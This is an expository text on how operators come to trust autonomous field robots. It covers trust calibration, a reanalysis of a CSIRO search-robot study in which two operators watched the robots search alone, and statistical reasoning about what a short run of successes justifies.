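# Operator trust in autonomous field robots: what people learn from watching them perform

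## Trust, reliance and transparency in work with autonomous robots

Autonomous field robots navigate places such as caves, mines, farmland and disaster sites on their own. A human operator often supervises several of them at once from a distance, using a map and camera images on a screen. The operator and robots form a human-autonomy team, in which people and autonomous machines depend on one another to do a shared task. Much of the operator's work is deciding whether to leave a robot alone or take over when it heads somewhere unexpected.

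A robot can fall or be damaged whether its operator takes over or leaves it alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with two expert operators of search robots after a series of test missions. In one mission, the rules barred the operator from steering, and he saw Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, walk into a grassy area and fall. He said he would have moved it away, which might have kept it upright. The operators had no way to get a fallen robot back on its feet. One operator also recalled a run in a cave where he and his colleague lacked confidence in the robots and took over. Their steering made robots roll over and damaged the hardware.

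An operator who chooses between manual control and autonomy sees only how that choice turned out and has to guess how the other would have gone. Nobody knows whether Spot would have stayed upright under manual control, or whether the cave robots would have got through on their own.

An intervention is any act by which an operator redirects, steers or stops a robot that is acting on its own. Some interventions demand much more of the operator than others. In teleoperation, the operator drives the robot directly by remote control, typically with a joystick. In directed autonomy, the operator only assigns a task or marks an area to search first, and the robots do the rest on their own.

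### Trust and reliance

Whether an operator intervenes depends partly on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust, in terms researchers still use, as a person's attitude that an agent, in this case a robot, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust therefore matters only when the operator is unsure what the robot will do and could lose something by misjudging it.

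Reliance is the operator's behaviour, meaning whether they leave the robot to act, follow it, or take over. Competence is how well the robot actually performs a stated task under stated conditions. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) use "trustworthiness" for a broader property of the robot, which is how far its build, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance in a given setting. By their account, a robot can be safe and good at its task and still fall short if people have to watch it continuously or if it moves abruptly.

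Lee and See treat trust as one step in a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so anything that affects the later steps can make reliance differ from trust. For example, an operator might doubt both of his robots, one stuck at a doorway and the other on a hill that it may not manage. An operator whom Robinson and colleagues interviewed described much the same position. He said that with the joystick in hand "you can't do anything else", and that he would have had to choose one robot. If the operator in the example chooses the robot at the doorway, the one on the hill carries on by itself, and the mission log would show reliance on a robot that he does not trust.

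There is some evidence that people rely on robots even when they don't trust them. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people who supervised a robot rated their trust in it and then, on an 11-point scale, how far they had relied on it. The ratings rose together, but the best-fit line put reliance at 3.27 where trust was zero. Some of that may be noise, since people seemed less sure how to rate their reliance when their trust was low.

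Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recorded behaviour as well as opinions. Seventeen military aviators each did four trials of a simulated flying job with four subtasks, all of which they could hand to automation. The automation was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent reliable in others. The aviators' self-reported trust did not predict how they used it, but they more often followed a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, and a simulator leaves out most of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. Still, anyone who wants to predict operators' behaviour should record it as well as asking how they feel.

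People are more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, according to earlier research cited in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024). A skilled driver may therefore take over from a robot that a novice would leave alone, even if both trust the robot equally.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. A robot that has crossed forty piles of rubble without falling has a good record on rubble. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An operator would want to know whether the robot measures the gaps between stones before it steps, or steps without measuring and then tries to recover. Purpose is what the designers built the machine for and whether the present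 job falls within their intent. A robot built to search tunnels may be outside its purpose in an open field, even if it performed well underground.

An operator who watches a robot work learns about its performance, but may learn almost nothing about its process, meaning how it decides what to do. Suppose a robot keeps off a dangerous slope in six runs. It may have detected the danger every time, or it may have had nearer ground to explore each time, in which case a seventh run could take it straight onto the slope. The operator sees the same behaviour either way, and cannot learn which explanation is right by watching more runs of the same kind. Lee and See point out that people do infer process from performance, and that such inferences are a normal part of how trust forms. The risk is that an operator makes the inference without noticing, and credits the robot with an ability to sense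 danger that it does not have.

Operators have reason to care about how a robot works even while it keeps succeeding. Lee and See argue that trust with only one basis can be volatile, while trust with several is more robust. They draw this largely from research on trust between people, and they advise care in applying such findings to machines. A simpler reason, which does not depend on that research, is that a record of success covers only the conditions in which the robot earned it. When the conditions change, the operator needs some idea of how the robot works to judge whether the record still applies.

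An operator can learn how well a robot drives only while it is driving, so a record of its performance can be hard to get. Lee and See describe the resulting loop, in which people who distrust automation tend not to use it and so gather little information that could change their minds. Other people's trust grows with use. They may then check the automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

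### How well trust fits the robot

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's competence. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. Lee and See call the match "calibration" and add two further tests, resolution and specificity.

Some invented figures show why calibration on average is too weak a test. A robot gets across gravel in 90 percent of attempts, up stairs in 50 percent and over wet rock in 10 percent. Its operator expects it to succeed in 55, 50 and 45 percent of attempts. Averaged over the three surfaces, the operator is exactly right, at 50 percent. But a spread of 80 points in competence has shrunk to a spread of 10 points in trust. That is poor resolution, and it will lead the operator to fuss over the robot on gravel and pay it too little attention on wet rock. (Real trust is an attitude and does not come as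 a percentage. Questionnaires record it as a rating, which makes the comparison with competence harder.)

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the robot and to its competence at a given moment. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a robot's driving but doubt its ability to recognise a survivor, while one whose trust has low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole machine. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in competence over time. If mud covers a sensor halfway through a mission, the robot's competence drops at once. Trust with high temporal specificity drops with it, but trust with low temporal specificity follows only the long-run record. For field robots, the useful sense of calibrated trust is the demanding one, in which trust rises and falls with competence across tasks and conditions.

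More trust is not always better. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue for aiming at a suitable level of trust instead of the highest one, and treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. The warning is sensible, but judging whether a rating is too high also requires knowing how the robot performs, since even moderate trust is too much for one that falls on most slopes.

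### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

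Overtrust can produce misuse and undertrust can produce disuse, but people also misuse systems that they have reason to doubt. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes how US Army Patriot missile crews fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew members. Investigators later found that the operators had followed the system's automated threat classification even though they had seen that the system was unreliable. Lower trust would not obviously have saved the aircraft, since the crews already had reason to distrust the system and complied anyway. A remedy would have had to change how the crews' attitudes towards the system affected their actions.

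Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which are more likely when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, a tilt alarm might catch every real danger and go off wrongly in only 1 percent of safe minutes. If one minute in a thousand is dangerous, the alarm will still give about ten false warnings for every true one. An operator who learns from this record to ignore the alarm will also ignore it when the danger is real.

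### Transparency, predictability, legibility and explanation

Transparency is how far a robot lets people see its state, reasons, plans and limits. A display that shows the battery charge, the planned route and the areas the robot rates as impassable makes the robot more transparent. An explanation is narrower and gives a reason for a particular action, for instance that the robot turned back because it had lost its radio link.

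Predictability and legibility are properties of a robot's behaviour that researchers often confuse with transparency and with each other. Behaviour is predictable when an observer who knows the robot's goal can anticipate what it will do. It is legible when the robot's motion quickly and clearly reveals a goal the observer does not yet know. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of an assistive arm holding a cup. If a person cannot tell whether the arm is about to hand the cup over or set it down, its motion is not legible. The two properties can conflict. A robot that swings wide to the left well before a fork in a tunnel shows early which branch it will take, but an observer who already knew its destination would expect a straighter path.

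A robot with very little transparency can still be predictable if the operator has seen it often enough to learn how it behaves. Transparency also doesn't guarantee predictability, since a screen may accurately show a route that the robot revises every few seconds, and the operator will see each plan without being able to anticipate the next.

*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) cites user studies in which people trusted more transparent systems more, and separate evidence that explanations can increase trust in robots. Higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low to begin with. Extra information can also add to the operator's workload, as *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* notes, so an operator with no attention to spare may benefit less from a more detailed display than its designer would hope.

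### What sets field robots apart

Most of these ideas came from work on aircraft, ships, process plants and laboratory simulations. They are harder to apply to field robots, which often work on unknown terrain, where past performance is a less reliable guide to what a robot will do. Robinson and colleagues modelled their missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which robot teams searched underground courses they had not seen before. Even on a familiar test site, the researchers rearranged barriers and passages each day.

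Communications are unreliable too. Underground teams drop radio relays behind their robots to extend the network, and when a relay fails to come online, the operator may get no data back. Without a link, the operator cannot intervene, whether or not they trust the robot. Some faults stay hidden even when the link works. One operator said he could not tell that a robot had a motor fault until he checked on it and saw that it had not moved. He was supervising several robots at the time, and each operator in the test missions had three or four. An operator's trust in one robot therefore partly determines how much attention they have left for the others.

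Finally, researchers have few field trials to learn from, whereas a laboratory can repeat the same simulated task hundreds of times. Robinson and colleagues had sixteen missions totalling ten hours, and the robots searched without an operator's direction in only six of them. After watching those six, the two operators reported more trust in the robots, although they could not always tell why the robots acted as they did.

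This leaves open whether trust that grows in this way follows the robots' real competence, so that it would fall again on ground where they do badly. It also leaves open what transparency would add, given that operators can come to trust robots without much of it. Answering either question requires measuring the operator's trust and the robot's competence separately, under the conditions in which the operator will have to rely on the robot.

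## Search missions in which operators watched the robots work alone

Robinson and colleagues studied two operators. Each man searched a course with full control over a team of robots, then watched a robot team search the same course without his direction. The study appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025.

### The competition behind the missions

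The missions copied the format of the Subterranean Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. Its scenario was a rescue after a mine collapse, an earthquake or an accident in a cave. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) explains that only robots could enter the course and only one person could command them. A team scored a point for each hidden object that it identified correctly and located to within five metres. The objects included ropes, helmets, backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. In the final, teams could submit only 45 reports for 40 objects, so a supervisor had to limit guesses.

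Teams had good reason to let their robots work alone, because each had one supervisor and radio contact was patchy. One team in an early round drove its robots by video link and could control only one at a time. By contrast, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a fleet in which every robot could operate without human intervention. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, entered a team with the drone company Emesent and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team's robots mostly operated on their own, but the supervisor could assign them tasks, give them waypoints or drive them. CSIRO reported that the team tied for the top score of 23 points in the September 2021 final and placed second on a tie-break.

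Robinson and colleagues used two kinds of robot from that team. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) describe both in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*. The All Terrain Robot (ATR) runs on tracks and weighs 90 kilograms. It handles rough ground well, but at 78 centimetres wide it barely fits through an 80-centimetre doorway. Spot is faster, climbs stairs and fits through narrower passages, but its battery lasts only 40 to 45 minutes when it carries its sensors.

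The robots use a shared map to decide where to go. Software marks the map's frontiers, the boundaries between ground that a robot has seen to be passable and ground that no robot has seen. It groups nearby frontiers into exploration tasks, and the robots bid for them. Every task carries the same basic reward, so a robot's preference depends mainly on how hard the route is to travel. The software also penalises robots for sharing a route out from the base, to encourage them to spread out.

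In directed autonomy, the operator can also cancel a task or prioritise everything beyond a junction, even if no robot has seen that area yet. A coloured ring around each robot's marker shows the robot's radio link status, how much of its data has yet to arrive, its mission status and any errors.

A person still has to check what the robots find, because their detectors raise many false alarms. In one half-hour preliminary run in 2021, the CSIRO ground robots tried to send 188 visual reports to their supervisor, and only 13 were correct. About a quarter of the false ones came from robots that had detected objects on their own bodies, an error the team corrected before the next run.

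### From four cave runs to twelve missions

The experiment grew out of earlier runs. The competition's cave round was cancelled because of the pandemic, so the CSIRO team held its own in September 2020, in natural caves at Chillagoe in Queensland. Robinson and colleagues reviewed the logs of four one-hour runs and found that the operators had driven robots by hand for 8.65 minutes in total, or 3.6 percent of the time, mainly to send them to new areas. The team scored four points in each run, finding 16 objects in total out of a possible 44.

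Because operators drove the robots so little, the researchers thought full autonomy might be enough for the task. This was reasonable to test, but the logs were weak evidence for it. Two of the 16 finds came after operators had sent robots into new areas, and a minute of driving can determine where a robot spends the next twenty minutes.

The controlled experiment had twelve 30-minute missions over three consecutive days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Each day had a different course, with 16 objects spread over ground that included tunnels, stairs, ramps and loose rock. Most missions used two ATRs and one Spot, and missions 3 and 4 added a second Spot.

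Each operator did two missions on each course, one that he controlled and one that he watched. When controlling, he could do anything the competition allowed. When watching, he led the robots to the starting point, launched them and then had to leave them alone, even if they got stuck or headed for ground he knew would give them trouble. He still looked through their detections and submitted the ones he judged correct, but he could not correct a wrong label or position, even when the image gave him enough information to do so.

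The robots probably scored fewer points because of that restriction. In mission 1, for example, the operator had to work out the position of at least one object himself, and he doubted that the team could have scored it without him. But the staff helped the robots by placing radio relays before the missions, because placing relays during a search takes an operator's command. Robots that really had to search alone would have needed another way to keep in contact.

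Both operators were men aged 35 to 40 with degrees or similar training in mechatronics. Each had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, half of them as lead operator, and had worked with the system for at least two years.

### What the teams found

With an operator in control, the teams found 90 of 96 objects, or 94 percent. For the robots alone, Robinson and colleagues report 81, or 84 percent, but the mission tables in the preprint add up to 79. The reported total probably includes two objects from mission 8 that, according to the text, missed the 30-minute limit and did not score. One was a helmet that the robots detected 44 seconds after time ran out. No team found it in the other three missions on that course.

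The table gives the number of objects found in each mission, out of 16, with the mission number in brackets.

| Course | Operator 1 in control | Operator 1 watching | Operator 2 in control | Operator 2 watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 (1) | 15 (2) | 16 (3) | 13 (4) |
| 2 | 14 (5) | 7 (6) | 14 (7) | 14 (8) |
| 3 | 15 (9) | 14 (10) | 16 (11) | 16 (12) |
| Total out of 48 | 44 | 36 | 46 | 43 |

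By these figures, over six pairs of missions, the robots found eleven more objects with an operator in control than without one. In three of the pairs, they did equally well with and without the operator. Seven of the eleven objects come from one pair, missions 5 and 6. An added obstacle on course 2 had left only a narrow gap, and in mission 6 the robots struggled to reach the ground beyond it. They found six objects in the first twelve and a half minutes and then nothing for more than twelve minutes. On the same course in mission 8, robots working alone found 14 objects.

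Operators also had a modest advantage on other measures. Teams under an operator covered 17,714 square metres of distinct ground, against 15,937 for robots alone, and travelled 9,455 metres against 8,324. They made their first detection after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, against 3 minutes 2 seconds for robots alone.

The operators handled detections more slowly when they were also running the team. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were watching. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to score it, compared with 31 seconds when watching. Some of the difference may come from familiarity, since operators who were watching had just searched the same course themselves.

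Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events in the missions with an operator in control and three in the others. In mission 3, a safety observer stopped a robot that was trying to climb a steep ramp, and in mission 7 a Spot fell into a ditch. In mission 2, one robot caught on some equipment and another fell, and in mission 6 an ATR became tangled in temporary fencing. Two against three is too small a difference to show that operators made the robots safer. (The preprint also gives rates of one event per 563 and 371 minutes of robot time. Both look about twice too high, since 19 robots running for half an hour each make only 570 minutes in each condition. The error does not affect the comparison between the two.)

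### How much the operators did when they had control

Even when they had full control, the operators rarely drove. The robots spent 70 percent of mission time in directed autonomy and 12 percent in full autonomy. The operators drove for an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, and in at least one mission they did not drive at all. The preprint gives teleoperation's share of the time as 7.6 percent in one passage and 1.25 percent in another. Two minutes out of thirty is just under 7 percent, which is closer to the first figure.

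The experiment therefore compared robots that had occasional guidance with robots that had none. It provides little evidence about how either would compare with constant manual control. When the operators later talked about relying on the robots more, they already relied on them for most of a mission.

After each mission the operators filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. They rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher for the missions they had controlled, even though they had guided the robots only occasionally. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. One operator said watching was less stressful because he did not have to worry about making bad decisions, but more frustrating because he wanted to help.

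### What they said about trust

The researchers interviewed the operators for about ten minutes after each mission. The preprint reverses the two men's labels between its score tables and its quotations, and calls one of them "A" in places. Here, Operator 1 is the man who took missions 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as in the score tables, and the mission number attached to a quotation shows who was speaking. (Two remarks about mission 12 carry the wrong man's label even under this rule, and play no part in what follows.)

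Operator 2 was enthusiastic from the start, saying after he watched mission 4 that the autonomy worked really well and needed little intervention from him. In mission 8, he expected the robots' choice of route to leave them too little time to cover the course. They covered it in time, and he admitted, "I think I predicted incorrectly". He concluded that he should "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene. By mission 12, he thought the robots had covered the course faster than he had. The tables support this, showing that the robots detected their sixteenth object after 25 minutes 34 seconds, almost four minutes sooner than in the mission he had controlled.

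Operator 1 also came to think better of the robots, but with more reservations. After mission 10, he said he might rely on the autonomy "a bit more" and that the robots were more capable than he had given them credit for. He added that they were probably less efficient than when he could intervene.

The operators had seen about 100 runs before these six half-hour missions, three for each man, but in most of that earlier work they could take over as soon as they had doubts. They would therefore often have missed the cases in which the robot went on to solve the problem, which may be why the missions surprised them. Operator 2 recalled that he and a colleague had struggled for a long time with wanting to take over "because you don't trust them". He thought watching the robots work alone would be a good way to train new operators.

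He also said that the autonomy had improved significantly in the previous six to twelve months, so the earlier distrust may have been justified. If it had improved, part of the growth in his trust was a delayed response to better software, and watching the missions helped him catch up. Taking over from the robots might have become a mistake only during those months.

Kottege and colleagues similarly write that weekly test sessions strengthened the competition team supervisor's confidence in what each type of robot could and could not do. The test site had industrial buildings, a terrain park and a long artificial tunnel. Such trust can be quite specific. For example, the team sent Spots to areas with stairs and narrow passages, and relied on the ATRs where it needed a sturdier robot.

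### What they could not understand

Even after watching the robots succeed, the operators did not always understand why the robots had succeeded, or why they sometimes stopped making progress. After mission 10, Operator 1 complained that robots got stuck outdoors because the software "sees gigantic frontiers that it thinks it should do". One robot had kept working through small corners and leftover frontiers while a large part of the course went unsearched.

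His explanation may have been slightly wrong. Kottege and colleagues say that an earlier method of estimating rewards, based on how much new space a robot might see, sometimes drew robots away from interesting areas towards more open ones, so they replaced it with the fixed reward. If the missions used the newer method, a frontier's size did not make it more attractive. A more likely cause is that open ground keeps producing new frontiers close to the robot, and the robot tends to choose tasks that are easy to reach.

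The two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a robot is next to a small side tunnel and some distance from a large field. If it chooses areas by size, it will leave for the field, but if it chooses them only by how easy they are to reach, it will search the tunnel first. An operator who wrongly believes it chooses by size might intervene to keep it near the tunnel when it would have searched there anyway.

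In mission 6, a robot got through a narrow gap behind a building and then did not carry on. Operator 1 was surprised to see that the software had generated no task for it on the far side. He thought a short push past the gap would have restarted the search. Kottege and colleagues describe a mechanism that could have this sort of effect. When a robot repeatedly fails to get through somewhere, the software treats that connection in the map as blocked, and correcting the map can take some time. Nobody reports whether this happened in mission 6, and the operator could not tell during the search.

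The operator received no report of some failures, such as motor faults. The competition team had the same problem on a larger scale. Within the first ten minutes of the team's first preliminary run in Louisville, a Spot lost contact with the base and fell while crossing train tracks. The supervisor's station did not receive the data showing the fall until late in the run, after another robot had made contact with the fallen one.

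Course 3 included a rocky playground where Operator 1 thought that a Spot would almost certainly fall. In mission 10 the Spot did not go in, and he put this down to luck. He said that he would believe more in the robot's abilities if he knew that it had sensed the danger and decided to stay out. A less careful observer could have inferred how the robot works from how it performed, and concluded that Spots avoid dangerous rocks.

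### What they asked for

Both operators wanted more information. Operator 2 asked for alerts so he could get to a faulty robot sooner. Operator 1 asked for a more detailed picture of the terrain and warnings about areas that might be dangerous for a robot. He also wanted colour added to the point clouds, the three-dimensional maps the robots build from laser measurements.

Robinson and colleagues sum up such requests as a wish for robots to communicate their view of the world and their plans more effectively. The quoted remarks support the first part but say little about plans. Even when the researchers asked how the robots' behavior could be easier to understand, Operator 1 mostly described more capable robots, which would avoid difficult areas and cope with open ground outdoors. He may have been right to focus on capability, because a robot that stops searching for no good reason would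 still need help even if it explained itself perfectly.

The researchers suggest that operators may have intervened unnecessarily because the robots' errors and intentions were poorly communicated. This is plausible, especially when a robot pauses to plan and looks stuck, but they did not test it. Testing it would have required varying how much the operators' displays revealed about the robots' intentions, counting the interventions with each display, and finding a way to judge which ones were unnecessary.

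### Whether trust followed what each man saw

Robinson and colleagues pool the two operators' remarks when they report that trust rose. They did not compare what each man saw with what he said, but we can do so roughly by considering each man's remarks separately.

Operator 2 watched the robots find 43 of 48 objects and gave most of the praise. Operator 1 watched them find 36 of 48 and was more doubtful. After mission 10, he said that the reliability of the system in general was "still not there". All three safety events in the watched missions also occurred while he was watching. Broadly, the operator who saw the better performance expressed more trust, as one would expect if trust follows competence.

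The details fit less well, because the whole difference between the two totals comes from course 2, where the robots did badly in mission 6. On the other two courses, each man saw the robots find 29 of 32 objects. On the first day, the operator who saw the better score was also the more critical. Operator 1 watched the robots find 15 objects and talked about what he would have done better, although he also said at one point that they seemed to be going perfectly. Operator 2 watched them find 13 and was full of praise.

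The fall in mission 2 may have affected Operator 1 more than the score did. In mission 4, no robot needed an emergency stop and a single Spot cleared the whole tunnel, which impressed Operator 2. Alternatively, Operator 2 may have been more inclined to trust the robots from the beginning. Nobody measured either man's trust before the first mission, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

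The operators also did not see the final scores during the missions. Some objects had the wrong position in the scoring system, and the researchers corrected the affected scores afterwards. The tables give no scoring time for 11 of the 79 objects that the robots found alone, probably because the system rejected those reports at first. Without those 11 objects, Operator 1 would have seen a total of 30 and Operator 2 a total of 38, a gap of eight instead of seven. Both men would have thought that the robots were doing worse than they were. This might explain why Operator 1 believed he could have scored two more points in mission 2, although by the corrected score only one object was left to find.

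The content of the operators' comments is more informative than their tone. Operator 1's overall opinion of the robots improved, but he still had doubts about open ground, dangerous rocks and general reliability, and he had seen problems with open ground and reliability. His trust therefore had fairly good resolution in Lee and See's sense. Operator 2's trust was also partly specific. After mission 11 he said that the robots did well "particularly on this course" and that an operator should still watch them in narrow gaps. But after mission 12 he recommended starting any new course in the belief that the autonomy can be trusted, which is too broad a rule to base on three missions at one test site.

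The robots had done much worse elsewhere, even with an operator's help. The CSIRO team scored 23 of a possible 40 points in the competition final and found 16 of 44 objects in the Chillagoe caves. Those courses were harder, and the cave runs used older software. Still, an operator whose trust was right for a site where the robots find 82 percent of the objects on their own would trust them far too much in a cave where they find about a third.

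### How much the interviews can show

The study had only two operators, and both were close to the project. One said he was part of the team setting up the experiment. People who have spent years on a system may enjoy seeing it succeed and may also know its faults better than anyone else, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a firefighter seeing the robots for the first time would react.

Each operator controlled the robots on a course before he watched them search it alone. He therefore knew the layout, and the objects had not moved. He could judge the robots' route better because he could compare it with his own. But some of the behaviour he found clear and logical may have been easy to follow only because he already knew where the robots ought to go. Because the order was fixed, the effects of the two conditions also cannot be separated from those of practice, fatigue and wear on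 the robots.

The safety observers took on part of the risk that makes trust matter. Operator 1 said after mission 2 that he did not concentrate much on the robots' safety because he knew that other people were watching them. In mission 8, a robot wandered into an area that staff had meant to close off. Staff stopped the robot and then restarted it, but in a real disaster it might have stayed there.

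The researchers did not use a trust scale, and none of the six interview questions they list mentions trust. The list is incomplete, since they also asked about changes in operating style and about explainability. Unprompted remarks about trust can be more convincing than answers to a leading question. But without a scale or a fixed question, there is no way to tell how much trust rose, or whether it rose more for one man than for the other.

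The claim that the operators would intervene less also rests on their stated intentions. Each man took control again the day after he had watched the robots work alone, which would have allowed a rough check on his behaviour, but Robinson and colleagues do not report whether he intervened less than before. The interviews suggest that neither man found it easy to hold back, at least on the second day. Operator 1 said after mission 5 that he had felt the need to intervene more often, perhaps because the course was harder or because trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. In mission 7, Operator 2 took the joystick after he saw a Spot go down and time running out, and he mentioned "panic" when asked what had made him switch from autonomy to driving.

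Both operators said they were only slightly involved on the third day, when they controlled missions 9 and 11. They may have come to trust the robots more, but Operator 1 also found course 3 less like a maze than the previous course, with fewer narrow gaps. An easier course would have given them less reason to intervene whether or not they trusted the robots.

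## What a run of successes justifies, and how trust is modelled

The two operators in the Brisbane search missions trusted the robots more after each had watched three half-hour searches. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much an observer can learn about a robot's competence from three searches. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much an observer's confidence should rise after each success. Models of how people's trust actually changes often predict a different level of trust from the one the evidence supports.

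### Updating after each run

Suppose a robot has some fixed chance, p, of completing a search, and one search has no effect on the next. An observer who knows nothing about the robot could start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A Beta distribution describes beliefs about p with a curve that shows how plausible each value is. The curve's height is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), where a and b set its shape. When both equal 1, the curve is flat, which represents this observer's starting belief.

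When the robot succeeds, the observer multiplies the height of the curve at each p by p, because p is the chance that a robot with that success rate would succeed. This adds 1 to a. When the robot fails, the observer multiplies the height by 1 − p, which adds 1 to b. The observer's probability that the next search will succeed is then a / (a + b).

That probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three, so each success adds less than the one before. If the fourth search fails, a is 4 and b is 2, and the probability falls back to 2/3, its value after one success. Even before that failure, the observer should not have been very sure of the 4/5 estimate, because there was still a 5 percent chance that the robot's true success rate was below 47 percent.

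How much three successes should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. An observer who starts with a = 8 and b = 2 expects the robot to succeed 80 percent of the time, and three successes should raise that to 85 percent. A sceptic who starts with a = 2 and b = 8 expects 20 percent, and the same three successes should raise that to 38 percent.

The operators in the search missions had experience of about 100 earlier runs. If 80 of those had gone well and each counted as much as a new run, three more successes would have justified raising the expected success rate by less than one percentage point. But in most of the earlier runs the operators could take over, and the software had improved since, so those runs were weak evidence of how the current robots would do alone. If each earlier run counted a tenth as much as a new one, the justified rise would be nearly five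 points.

### What a clean record rules out

Another calculation needs no starting belief. A robot that fails in a fraction q of its runs has a (1 − q)^n chance of completing n runs without a failure. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A robot with a higher failure rate would complete all n runs less than 5 percent of the time, so an observer who sees n successes and no failures can rule out higher rates at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

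After three clean runs, the bound is 63 percent, because a robot that fails at that rate will still complete three runs in a row one time in 20. The bound falls just below 5 percent after 59 clean runs and below 1 percent after 299. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50, and uses 3/n as a quick approximation, where n is the number of clean trials.

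The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. If the robot was reliable, an operator who refused to use it until the bound fell to 5 percent would lose a lot of useful work. Where failures do little harm, the best estimate of the failure rate is a better guide than the bound.

Applying either method to the watched missions requires a definition of success. If success means finding at least 13 of the 16 objects, Operator 2 saw three successes, while Operator 1 saw two successes and a failure. Starting from the flat curve, Operator 2 should give the next mission an 80 percent chance of success and Operator 1 should give it 60 percent, so the two could have reasoned correctly and still disagreed. If success means finding at least 15 objects, each saw one success in three missions, and both should say 40 percent. Someone who sets the threshold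 after seeing the scores can therefore choose whether the two estimates differ.

### Why 48 objects are not 48 trials

Counting objects instead of missions gives a larger sample, but it solves the problem of small numbers only if the objects are independent trials. Operator 2 watched the robots find 43 of 48 objects. If those trials were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the robots' detection rate would run from 78 to 95 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

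Whatever stops a robot from reaching one object tends to stop it from reaching those nearby, so the discoveries were not independent. In mission 6, the robots had trouble getting past a narrow gap and missed nine of the 16 objects. Over all six watched missions, they found 82 percent. If each object had separately had an 82 percent chance of discovery, a mission as bad as mission 6 would happen about once in 1,700 attempts, but it happened once in six.

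The scores also show roughly how much this matters. Treating all 96 objects in the watched missions as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way around the figure of 82 percent. Treating the six missions as the trials gives about 21 points, which is so wide that the upper end of the interval goes past 100 percent. (With only six missions, one of them very poor, the second margin is itself rough.)

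*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark that tests robots on simulated factory work, has a similar difficulty because each job in a run starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind. It advises testers to treat the run as the unit of analysis or to correct for the links between jobs, and warns that the standard corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. Gao and colleagues likewise write that an episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial.

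Even six may be too high a count for the search missions. The robots ran two missions on each of three courses, so both missions on course 2 included the same narrow gap. The number of courses matters more than the number of missions for predicting how the robots would do on a fourth course.

### Rare damage and new sites

Operator 1 saw safety events in two of the three missions he watched, while Operator 2 saw none. This difference may be due to chance. If one mission in three has a safety event, an observer who watches three missions will see none about 30 percent of the time.

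Rarer failures are harder still to notice. If one mission in 20 destroys a robot, an observer has an 86 percent chance of seeing no robot destroyed in three missions, and a 74 percent chance in six. Yet over 100 missions the team would expect to lose five robots. An observer who counts the objects found would not learn of this risk from the count.

Engineers can look for rare failures more directly by searching a simulator for the disturbances that make a robot fail. Gao and colleagues point out that the findings depend on the simulator's physics and on the disturbances it includes. If the simulator has no loose rock, for instance, engineers will not discover from it that the robot slips on loose rock.

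More missions at an old site cannot show how reliable a robot will be at a new one. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts. When one of the extra objects was red, the arm succeeded in 4 of 50. At 95 percent confidence, the lower bound on the success rate was 64 percent in the first setting and 3.5 percent in the second. The first 50 attempts gave an observer sound statistical grounds for trusting the arm, but those grounds no longer applied once there was a second red object on the table.

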